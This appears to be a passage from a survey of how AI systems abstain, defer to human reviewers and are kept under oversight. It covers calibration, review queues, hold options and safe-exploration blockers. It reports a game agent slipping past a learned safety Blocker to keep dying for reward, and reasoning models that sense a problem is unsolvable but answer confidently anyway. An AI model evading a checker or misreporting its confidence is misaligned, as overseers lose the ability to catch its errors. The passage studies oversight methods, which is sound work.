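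The bound comes from the binomial distribution. Say 500 examples lie above a threshold and the network got all of them right. If the true error rate were b, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − b)⁵⁰⁰. That chance drops to one in a thousand when b is about 1.4%, so the overseer can be 99.9% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. (The full method uses a slightly stricter bound because it tries several thresholds.)

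The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities for this to work, but they should rank the examples well. If they rank them poorly, the system will abstain more often or miss the target, though the bound it reports is still valid.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, using a network with an error rate of about 6.5%. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 2%, it answered 85%. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the same kind of network had to abstain on 77% of the images to meet the 2% target. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that a self-driving car could use such a method to hand control to its driver when it is unsure.

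*Conformal prediction* gives a similar guarantee for sets of answers. The system produces a set that contains the right answer with a probability the overseer chooses. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used this method to build a robot planner called KnowNo, described in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists several possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.

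To decide which options to keep, the developers first collect calibration scenarios in which they know the right step. They score each scenario as 1 minus the probability the model gave that step, so a higher score means a worse prediction. With 99 scenarios and a target success rate of 85%, they sort the scores and use the 85th lowest as the cut-off. The score of a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has an 85% chance of being no higher than the cut-off.

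If the cut-off is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. When the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks the person to choose. When they get 0.9 and 0.06, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead without asking.

The guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor. In one set of tasks, Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E regardless of what they contained. The planner still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

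Ren and colleagues also had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of trials with KnowNo, and in 38% when it always took the most probable option without asking. But KnowNo asked for help in 92% of trials, and the guarantee requires a person who responds and chooses correctly. If nobody had been there and the robot had stopped whenever it needed to ask, it could have finished at most 8% of trials.

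### When new cases differ from old ones

Both methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration data. More exactly, every case must be an independent draw from the same distribution.

An agent can break this assumption just by acting, because each action changes what it will face next. Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each task by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. This restores the guarantee, but only for new tasks of the same kind.

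*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. *Ambiguity* means more than one answer fits the case, as with the two bowls. *Novelty* means the case is unlike the training data. A confidence threshold is better suited to ambiguity, because the confidence score may be wrong when the case is novel. For example, a coding agent working on an unfamiliar billing system could assign 97% confidence to a bad guess.

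Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested a filter for a language model's answers on questions from a different set than the one used to calibrate it. Moon asked the model whether its own answer was correct, converted the probability it gave to "yes" into an estimated chance of being right, and released the answer only if the estimate exceeded 75%. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied them to another, PopQA, the filter released answers to 29% of the questions, but so many were wrong that the model would have scored better by never answering. When Moon calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the filter was too cautious, but it didn't make the model score worse than never answering. The overseer can't easily tell in advance which kind of shift to expect.

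Even when nothing shifts, these guarantees apply only on average. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 10 wrong, which meets a 1% error target. If 980 of the actions were text edits with 2 errors and 20 were database deletions with 8, the agent got 40% of the deletions wrong. An overseer who cares about deletions has to calibrate on them separately, with far fewer examples.

### How well language models abstain

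In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. In an example from the paper, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Asking for the weight or pointing out that it's missing counts as abstaining. No model abstained well across all the sets, and larger Llama models did hardly better than small ones.

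Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained to reason step by step with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, although they answered more of the answerable questions correctly. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite final answer, and sometimes they invented the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewarded confident, definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but didn't say so.

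Two pairs of models from 2025 are weak evidence for a general rule, and results from 2026 are more mixed. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gave ten models conflicting information in different forms, such as sound and video. Asking the models to reason step by step made eight of them better at judging when to abstain, but they still fell well short of human judgement. When every source conflicted, people abstained about 98% of the time, while no model abstained more than 82%.

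*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models on four sets of questions. In all sixteen combinations, the models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on questions they had got right. So reasoning models have some ability to abstain on questions they are likely to get wrong, even if they use it too little.

An overseer also needs to control how cautious the model is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, abstained half the time when its calibrated confidence was about 77%. Under Chow's rule, a 77% threshold would be right if abstaining were 23% as bad as a wrong answer (d = 0.23), but no overseer chose that value.

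Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help a model's score. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that leaderboards also can't distinguish a model with 85% accuracy that abstains on 5% of questions from one with the same accuracy that abstains on 40%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the confidence threshold in the prompt. In the version Moon tested, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

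Moon gave this rule to 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did.

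Larger models follow the threshold somewhat better. Moon reports that four frontier models in an earlier case study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had never answered. Moon's own experiments cover only short factual questions and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how the best current models behave as agents.

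Training can help, but its effects were fragile in Moon's experiments. Moon trained one small model to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.3. The model should have answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, but it answered 17% at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. Training on four thresholds mostly put the answer rates in the right order. Even then, asking for a short reply raised the share of questions the model answered at 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

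Software outside the model can apply the threshold reliably. With Moon's filter, calibrated on the same kind of questions, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The filter depends on a good estimate of the chance of being right, so it matters whether current models can supply one.

### How accurate their confidence is

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on nearly all its answers but was right on about 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean tasks and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

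Under Chow's rule with d set to 0.05, a system that uses GPT-5.6-sol's confidence without correction will release nearly every answer, since 98% is above the 95% threshold. Because of that gap, each answer then has an expected loss of about 0.18, more than three times the loss from abstaining.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models by the squared error of their stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Two models beat the one human tester. More reasoning and larger size generally helped, but some newer models were worse calibrated than older ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident, so it would abstain more often than it should.

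An overseer can correct confidence reports that are consistently too high or too low. If a model is right 82% of the time when its stated confidence is 98%, the software can replace 98 with 82. But if its stated confidence is 98% for nearly every answer, the correction doesn't help separate good answers from bad ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows formally that calibration alone can't repair a bad ranking of answers by confidence.

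Some evidence suggests that frontier models can rank their chances of success even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and gave each a probability of success. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its probabilities ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time (a ranking score of 0.714), compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for deciding which results to check first, but it would be a weak basis for accepting any of them unchecked.

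### When nobody can take the case over

Chow's rule treats d as fixed, but the cost of abstaining depends on who can take over. Suppose that in the afternoon the coding agent isn't sure whether a database column is still in use. If it abstains, the engineer checks within ten minutes, which costs $50. If it wrongly deletes the column, she notices and restores it, which costs $1,000. So d is $50/$1,000, or 0.05, and the agent should delete the column only if it is at least 95% sure the column is unused.

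At 3 a.m. nobody can check whether the column is safe to delete, so leaving it alone keeps the billing report slow until nine, which costs $300. If a wrong deletion still costs $1,000, d rises to 0.3 and the threshold falls to 70%. An agent with an 80% chance of being right would leave the column alone in the afternoon and delete it at night. The agent therefore acts more freely when nobody can check, which is the opposite of what a throttle would do.

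When abstaining is as bad as an error, the threshold is zero and the agent should always act. With only two possible answers, it should always act even when abstaining is better than an error, because a blind guess is right half the time and abstaining is never worth more than 0.5.

Limiting the number of abstentions has the same effect as setting a higher penalty for abstaining. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes settings where the limit comes from how fast someone can process the abstained cases. In the example with 100 questions, a team that can review 60 cases allows a threshold of 0.95. If it can review only 10, the threshold has to drop to 0.7, and with no reviewers the system answers everything. Reviewers with limited time also have to choose which cases to take, and a single threshold handles this poorly when some errors are more harmful than others.

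The calculation went wrong for the database because it left the cost of an error unchanged. At night a wrong deletion goes unnoticed for six hours, and the damage might come to $30,000. Then d is 300 / 30,000 = 0.01, and the threshold rises to 99%. If C is verification capacity, D(C) the cost of abstaining and L(C) the cost of an error, then

threshold = 1 − D(C) / L(C).

When capacity falls, the cost of abstaining and the cost of an error usually both rise, and the agent should become more cautious only if the cost of an error grows by a larger factor. Here the cost of abstaining rose sixfold and the cost of an error thirtyfold, so the agent should have become more cautious. If an error had cost only $3,000 at night, the threshold would have fallen to 90%, and the agent should have acted on somewhat weaker evidence than in the afternoon.

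Chow's rule can accommodate changing costs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), for example, states it with a separate cost of abstaining for each case. It is harder to get a confidence estimate good enough for a 99% threshold, even from an agent that isn't deliberately misreporting its confidence. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of the deletions it lets through at night are right, the company would need to check about 300 examples from similar nights and find no errors, and a small company may not delete that many columns in a year.

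## Sharing scarce reviewers among many cases

Chow's rule is applied to each case separately, with a preset penalty for passing it to a reviewer. In practice, many cases share a few reviewers, so sending one case to a reviewer leaves less time for the others. Researchers in machine learning and operations research have worked out how to divide that time, and they mostly recommend giving the AI more autonomy when reviewers are scarce, which is the opposite of a throttle.

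### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* means training a system to choose whether to decide each case itself or pass it to a person. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe how the idea grew out of the reject option. A system with a reject option passes a person the cases it is unsure about. Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that this ignores how well the person would do. A learning-to-defer system also estimates the person's chance of being right, and assigns the case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

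Suppose a fraud model's verdict on a bank application has a confidence of 60%, and the only analyst on duty gets applications like this one right 55% of the time. A system with a reject option would probably pass the case on because 60% is low, but a system that has learned to defer would keep it because the analyst is less likely to be right. If the model's confidence on another application is 90% but the analyst is right about that kind 97% of the time, the case should go to her.

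Some methods train the model and the deferral rule together and don't penalise the model for mistakes on cases that go to a person, so the model can specialise in the cases it keeps. Alves and colleagues argue that this is a bad idea in a real workplace, because the model ends up weakest on the cases it was supposed to pass on, and it has to decide those cases itself when the analysts go home. They therefore train the two parts separately. A coding agent trained by the joint method would be least reliable overnight, when no reviewers are available.

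### A daily limit for each reviewer

The basic rule does not account for workload. If one analyst is more accurate than the model and all her colleagues on every case, every case goes to her. Alves and colleagues' method, DeCCaF, limits how many cases each analyst can receive per batch, such as a day's work. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. Another, trained on past decisions, estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about a given case. This training requires only one analyst's decision per past case, which helps because few firms ask the whole team to review everything. A solver then searches for the assignment of the whole batch with the best expected result within the limits.

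When good reviewers are short of time, assigning a batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than assigning each case as it arrives. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right about case X and a 90% chance on case Y, while Ben has a 94% chance on X and 60% on Y. If X arrives first and goes to the best person available, Ana takes it and Ben gets Y, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving X to Ben and Y to Ana raises that to 1.84, because Ana is only 1 percentage point better than Ben on X but 30 points better on Y.

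Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of a million bank account applications. The applications were synthetic but modelled on real ones, and 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided the alerts among a classifier and nine analysts. In one setting, a missed fraud was given a weight of 1 and the wrongful rejection of an honest customer a weight of 0.057. The weighted errors per 100 cases totalled 4.58 when the classifier decided everything, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method and 3.4 with DeCCaF. Over six settings, DeCCaF reduced the weighted total by 8.4% on average and was significantly better than the earlier method in five.

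The analysts were simulated, though, by flipping correct labels with a probability that depended on the application, and real analysts may make less predictable mistakes. Even with simulated analysts, the estimates of which decisions an analyst would get right were worse than guessing in the two settings where false alarms were penalized least. In one of those settings, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

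DeCCaF must assign every case to exactly one decision-maker, so if analysts leave and their colleagues are already at their limits, the classifier decides the remaining cases.

### The price of a review

If an analyst can review at most twenty cases a day, the twentieth uses no more of her capacity than the first, and she cannot review a twenty-first. In a queue, the burden grows more gradually, because each extra case makes others wait. Wang and Rachev (2026) argue in *Operating Imperfect AI* that this waiting is the true burden of using a fixed team of reviewers, and that most earlier work on deferral left it out by assigning the same burden to every review.

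Suppose an engineer reviews six changes an hour and five new ones arrive each hour. One extra change takes ten minutes of her time, so every change that arrives before she next clears her queue waits ten minutes longer. If twelve changes are already waiting, she reduces the queue by only one an hour and needs about twelve hours to clear it. About 60 changes arrive in that time, so the extra change adds about ten hours to their combined wait. It also waits two hours itself, which brings the total to about twelve hours. If only one change is waiting, she clears the queue in about an hour, and the total extra waiting is also about an hour. If each hour that a change waits costs the company $5, the same ten-minute review costs about $60 when the queue is long and $5 when it is short, on top of the engineer's pay.

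Wang and Rachev turn this into a rule. Let c be the direct cost of a review and V(n) the expected future cost when there are n cases in the queue. The system should send a case to a person when

expected cost of deciding alone ≥ c + V(n + 1) − V(n).

The difference V(n + 1) − V(n) is the loss from the extra waiting, and Wang and Rachev prove that it never falls as the queue grows. A case therefore has to be riskier to be reviewed when the queue is long. They call this "congestion shedding".

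They also prove a result in the other direction. When the model becomes less reliable, for instance because fraudsters have changed tactics, the system should send more cases to review and accept a longer queue while developers retrain the model. This holds only if the extra risk of letting the model decide alone is at least as large as the added harm from waiting, which is plausible when errors do much more harm than delays.

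### Queues in content moderation

Social media platforms have an extreme shortage of reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. In their model, software immediately keeps or removes each new post and can also queue it for a human reviewer, who may later reverse the decision. A wrong decision does harm in every period until someone corrects it or the post's lifetime ends.

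Suppose one post arrives per period, and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average. If the software decides everything, no one corrects its mistakes. If every post goes to the reviewers, their queue grows by about one post every two periods, until they are reviewing posts that hardly anyone still reads. Lykouris and Weng compare both policies with an ideal one that reviews half the posts without delay. Over a long run, the loss is twice that of the ideal policy when the software decides everything, and at least a third higher than the ideal when every post goes to a person.

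Platforms typically send a post to review when its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng show that in the worst case a fixed rule is no better than having no reviewers, because all the posts that arrive may fall outside the band. They propose a rule called BACID that depends on the queue. Let r be the expected harm per period if the software's decision stands, and ℓ the post's lifetime. A post goes to review when

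β × r × ℓ ≥ the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

The scaling factor β is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the number of types and the longest lifetime. With two types that both last 200 periods, β is 1/20. If one type is hard for the software to judge, with r = 0.4, the left side is 4, so a post of that type joins the queue when at most four others are waiting. For an easier type with r = 0.1, the limit is one. The rule uses the length of the queue to measure how scarce reviews are, so nobody has to calculate V.

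Under BACID, the excess loss grows with the square root of posts' lifetime, whereas under a fixed rule it can grow in proportion to the lifetime. Lykouris and Weng prove that in some settings no deterministic policy can improve on square-root growth. In a simulation where staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two, BACID's excess loss stayed close to zero. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that accounted for how many reviewers were on duty and how many posts were arriving. This suggests that staffing alone is a poor basis for setting an agent's permissions, since two reviewers with an empty queue can check an action sooner than nine with a backlog.

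### Learning only from reviewed cases

Reviews also give the system feedback on its reliability, which it doesn't get from cases it decides alone. Lykouris and Weng give an example with text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. The queue of text posts is always the longer one, so reviewers keep working on it and never reach a video. With no data on videos, the software leaves them all up. Lykouris and Weng propose reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type the software has too little data on.

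*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies this problem with language models. A model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The system then either gives the most common answer or puts the question in an expert's queue, which holds up to eight questions. It receives feedback on whether the model was right only for the questions it defers, and only after the expert has dealt with them.

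In the main tests a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. The expert had a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round. The price of a review is easiest to work out in the last round, when there are no later questions to hold up. With n questions waiting, it is

0.25 + 0.03 × (n + 0.65) / 0.35.

The system should defer when the chance of a wrong answer is greater than this price.

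| Questions already waiting | Price of a review | Defer if the answer's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 8 (queue full) | – | never |

With seven questions waiting, the best policy is to give out an answer even if it has only a 10% chance of being right. Saketos and colleagues prove that the price rises with the length of the queue in every round, and that 69% is the highest threshold these costs can produce.

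The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at first. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, uses a pessimistic estimate, roughly the lowest accuracy still compatible with the reviews so far. In a run of 100,000 rounds, if the expert has confirmed 20 out of 20 answers at some level, the estimate for that level is only about 50%. After 200 out of 200, it is about 93%. The system therefore requests more reviews at the start. A version that used the plain average could overestimate the model's accuracy after a few lucky answers, stop requesting reviews, and never get the ones that would have corrected the estimate.

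Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm with small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. In mathematics, the agreement score was informative enough that treating it as a probability worked about as well as KL-PBD. The score was much less informative on the medical questions, where the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%, even when all 20 answers agreed. Treating the score as a probability there led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the algorithm. These models are far weaker than current frontier systems, and the experts in the tests never made a mistake, so the numbers won't carry over to a company's agents. The problem with learning only from reviewed cases probably still applies, because it doesn't depend on the model's size.

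### Why a longer queue means less checking

In every model with a queue, the best rule has the system decide more cases alone as the queue grows. In the earlier notation, the set of actions the agent may take without approval, A(C), grows as verification capacity C falls, which a throttle forbids.

The mathematics is sound, but the result follows from the choice of options. A post is either up or down, an application is accepted or rejected, and a customer who asks a question gets an answer from someone. If the system can only act or defer, anything that makes deferring less attractive makes it act more often. This is often reasonable in content moderation, where a mistake does limited harm each hour and a person can reverse it later. It is much less reasonable for an agent about to delete a database.

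Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study another way to relieve the queue. In their model of customer service, a chatbot tries each task first and staff take over the ones it fails to resolve. The company chooses how many resources to give the chatbot for each task, so it can give the chatbot more to keep work away from busy staff. Montanari and colleagues prove that their policy keeps the queues from growing steadily, even though the chatbot's success rates are unknown at the start. However, the model depends on failures being visible, so that unresolved tasks can move on to a person. A customer whose problem persists will usually call back, but a coding agent that has deleted a column the company needs will report that the task is done.

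Economists have described the same effect of overload in firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which depends on who has the information. It lists overload among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority. A manager with forty proposals can reject any of them, but she doesn't have time to study them all, so she approves most on the subordinate's word. Likewise, when a company's reviewer is overloaded, the agent can in effect decide which changes go through, even though the company still requires approval for every one. The company's records will show the same autonomy as before, because nobody has changed the agent's permissions.

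Aghion and Tirole argue that overloaded managers lose some control, but that their subordinates show more initiative because they have more real authority. That may justify some overload in a firm. But a coding agent probably doesn't look harder for good changes when its reviewer is busy, so its overseer may lose control and get little in return.

### Adding the option to hold

Many agents can also hold an action, leaving it undone. Suppose a successful action is worth 1, a failed one costs 20, and holding costs 0.1. A review has a price of k and catches every failure. If the action has probability p of succeeding, the three options are worth:

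- acting alone: p − 20(1 − p) = 21p − 20
- sending it to review: p − k
- holding: −0.1

Review is better than acting alone when p is below 1 − k/20, and better than holding when p is above k − 0.1. With k = 0.2, the agent should send actions to review when its confidence is between 10% and 99%, hold those below 10%, and act alone on those above 99%. When no reviews are available, it should act if 21p − 20 is greater than −0.1, which means p above about 94.8%, and hold everything else.

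| Price of a review | Hold | Send to review | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | below 10% | 10% to 99% | above 99% |
| 0.6 | below 50% | 50% to 97% | above 97% |
| 1.0 | below 90% | 90% to 95% | above 95% |
| No reviews available | below 94.8% | – | above 94.8% |

As the price of review rises, the range of cases worth reviewing narrows at both ends, so the AI takes more of the safer actions unchecked and holds more of the riskier ones. The range also narrows when reviewers catch fewer failures. If a tired reviewer catches only half of them, then even at a price of 0.2 it is worth sending her only the actions between about 92% and 98%.

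To see the amounts involved, imagine an agent with 1,000 possible actions. It has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at 500 of them, 97% at 300 and 80% at the remaining 200. While reviews cost 0.2, it acts alone on the 500 safest and sends the rest to review. The total value is 798.5, with 2.5 expected failures. When the reviewers leave, the overseer could choose any of three rules:

| Rule with no reviewers | Actions taken alone | Actions on hold | Expected failures | Total value |
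|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 1,000 | 0 | 51.5 | −81.5 |
| Act above 94.8%, hold the rest | 800 | 200 | 11.5 | 538.5 |
| Hold everything that would have gone to review | 500 | 500 | 2.5 | 397.5 |

A system without a hold option would have to act on everything. That is only slightly better than switching the agent off, which would leave all 1,000 actions undone for a total value of −100. Most of the damage comes from the 200 actions with an 80% chance of success, and holding just those makes the agent useful again. Under the 94.8% rule, the agent takes fewer actions than the roughly 951 that went ahead with reviewers, but it takes 300 more unchecked actions and has more than four times as many failures.

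### When to hold everything that would have been reviewed

Holding every action that would have gone to review is a strict limit on autonomy. In this example it yields 141 less value than the 94.8% rule, because it holds 300 actions that were probably fine. But the example assumes that a held action is lost for good, that the probabilities are right, and that a failure does the same harm whether or not anyone is around.

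If a reviewer will see the held actions in the morning, holding an action only postpones it. Suppose the delay subtracts 0.1 from the action's value and the morning review subtracts 0.2. Holding is then worth p − 0.3, and acting alone is better only when p is above 98.5%. The 300 actions at 97% should now wait, and the strict throttle is the best of the three rules. But 500 held actions make a long queue at nine o'clock, which increases the value lost to each review. If that loss exceeds 0.5, the agent would have done better to act on the 300 overnight. Some holds also cause problems of their own, as when a robotaxi waits in traffic for a remote operator.

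When the shortage of reviewers is permanent, the queue never clears. Wang and Rachev consider a company that sets a firm limit on the risk it will accept without review. Suppose 100 tasks arrive per hour, the limit requires a person to review the riskiest 10, and two reviewers can handle 12 between them. When the model is in a bad spell, a person must review 20. If bad spells take up 10% of the time, the average load is 11 an hour and the reviewers can cope. If they take up 30%, the load is 13. Wang and Rachev prove that when the average load exceeds the reviewers' capacity, every policy either breaks the limit or lets the queue grow forever. Adjusting thresholds can't help, and the only remedies they see are hiring more reviewers or refusing tasks at the source. So if the overseer won't relax the limit and can't hire, the agent has to leave some work undone.

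A strict throttle is also right when the probabilities can't be trusted. In the test described earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on nearly all its answers and was right on about 82%. Suppose an agent had the same fault. During the day, with reviews at 0.2, its stated confidence is below the 99% threshold, so a person checks its actions and the overconfidence does no harm. At night, without reviewers, the threshold is 94.8% and the agent acts on nearly everything. Each action then has a real expected value of 21 × 0.82 − 20 = −2.78, compared with −0.1 for holding. The company may not have noticed the overconfidence during the day, because the reviewers kept correcting the results.

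A failure can also do more harm when nobody is there to limit the damage. If the harm rises from 20 by day to 109 at night, the threshold for acting alone stays at 99% without reviewers, and the strict throttle is exactly right. In the earlier example, the column deletion did thirty times as much harm at night. An increase that large would bring the harm to 600 per failure and the threshold to 99.8%, so the throttle should also withdraw permissions the agent had in the afternoon and make it hold the 500 actions it took alone then.

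Some failures are irreversible at any hour, such as deleting a database together with its backups. Suppose one such failure costs 2,000. In theory, the agent should act alone when its chance of success is above 99.99% if reviews cost 0.2, and above about 99.945% if no reviews are available, so it should still act unchecked slightly more often when reviews are scarce. But to be 95% confident that a group of actions succeeds at least 99.945% of the time, a company would need more than 5,000 past examples without a failure. Hardly any company will have that many records of database deletions, so the agent should hold the action until someone can check it.

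## Asking for help before irreversible steps

A company could collect data on database deletions by letting an agent delete thousands of columns and recording what breaks. *Safe exploration* is the study of how an agent can learn when some trials would do permanent damage. Most of this research concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to favour the actions that earn more.

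### Why ordinary guarantees allow disasters

Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its *regret*, which is how much less total reward it earns than the best policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation). An algorithm counts as good if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero over a long run. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per step, and an agent makes ten early mistakes that each add 1,000 to its regret, then acts perfectly. Its total regret stays at 10,000, so the average after ten million steps is only 0.001 and the algorithm meets the standard.

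That works only if the agent can go back to earning 1 per step after a mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two unlabelled actions. One leads to "Heaven", where the reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is low forever. The agent can't tell them apart without trying one, and if it picks the wrong one, its regret grows on every remaining step.

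Most guarantees about an agent's performance don't cover irreversible mistakes. Some researchers reset the agent to its starting point from time to time, and others assume that it can always get from any situation to any other. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent with a good policy that starts from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent trapped where no action would earn more then gets a perfect score, as would a coding agent for everything it did after deleting a database and its backups.

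Without such assumptions, the agent needs information that it can't safely get by trying things, and the obvious source is a person.

### Blocking bad actions during training

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games and stop it before it did anything catastrophic. The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours the game ran slowly, and whenever a catastrophe was about to happen, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

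Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from about 5,000 per million frames to about 100.

Penalties without blocking worked much less well. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing some. In Pong, this is probably because an agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops getting examples of it, so its network gradually forgets the danger. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker therefore has to stay on permanently.

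Road Runner also showed how a learned checker can fail. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing similar, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent found this gap through random trials and a reward for dying, without any plan to deceive. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

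The human labour is easy to estimate:

hours of watching = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the Blocker.

In Pong, a person had to watch the agent for about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts). Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that careful would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. The method takes more human time with a more careful agent because the agent makes fewer mistakes for the checker to learn from. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulation.

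Someone with no skill at the game could prevent all their catastrophes at the last moment, but many real catastrophes can't be prevented that late because the decisive mistake comes much earlier. Still, researchers continue to develop the approach for physical robots. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to interrupt the robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control, and a person can still take over if necessary.

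### Being right or saying "I don't know"

To avoid needing a person at every step, the agent has to recognise what it hasn't learned yet. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a strict standard for this, called KWIK. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within a fixed distance of the truth or say "I don't know", after which it receives the right answer (or a noisy observation of it). One inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the chance of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" responses must also have a limit, since otherwise the learner could pass by never answering.

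Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them. The owner wants to predict whether tonight's group will fight, but doesn't know who the two patrons are. With ten patrons, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs. The learning algorithm makes a prediction only if every pair that fits past evenings leads to the same one. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", observes the outcome, and rules out at least one pair. It can therefore output "I don't know" at most 89 times, while an algorithm that memorised the outcome for each possible group might need to observe all 1,024.

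This guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that the agent's own actions produce. The confidence thresholds discussed earlier lack this guarantee because they assume that new cases resemble old ones. But the stricter standard can require far more questions. Suppose an action is safe only if a certain set of conditions all hold, and the learner has to work out which ones from 40 yes-or-no features. A learner that is allowed to guess can do this with at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" about a million times. Random outcomes increase the number further. Estimating a single probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 observations by Li and colleagues' formula.

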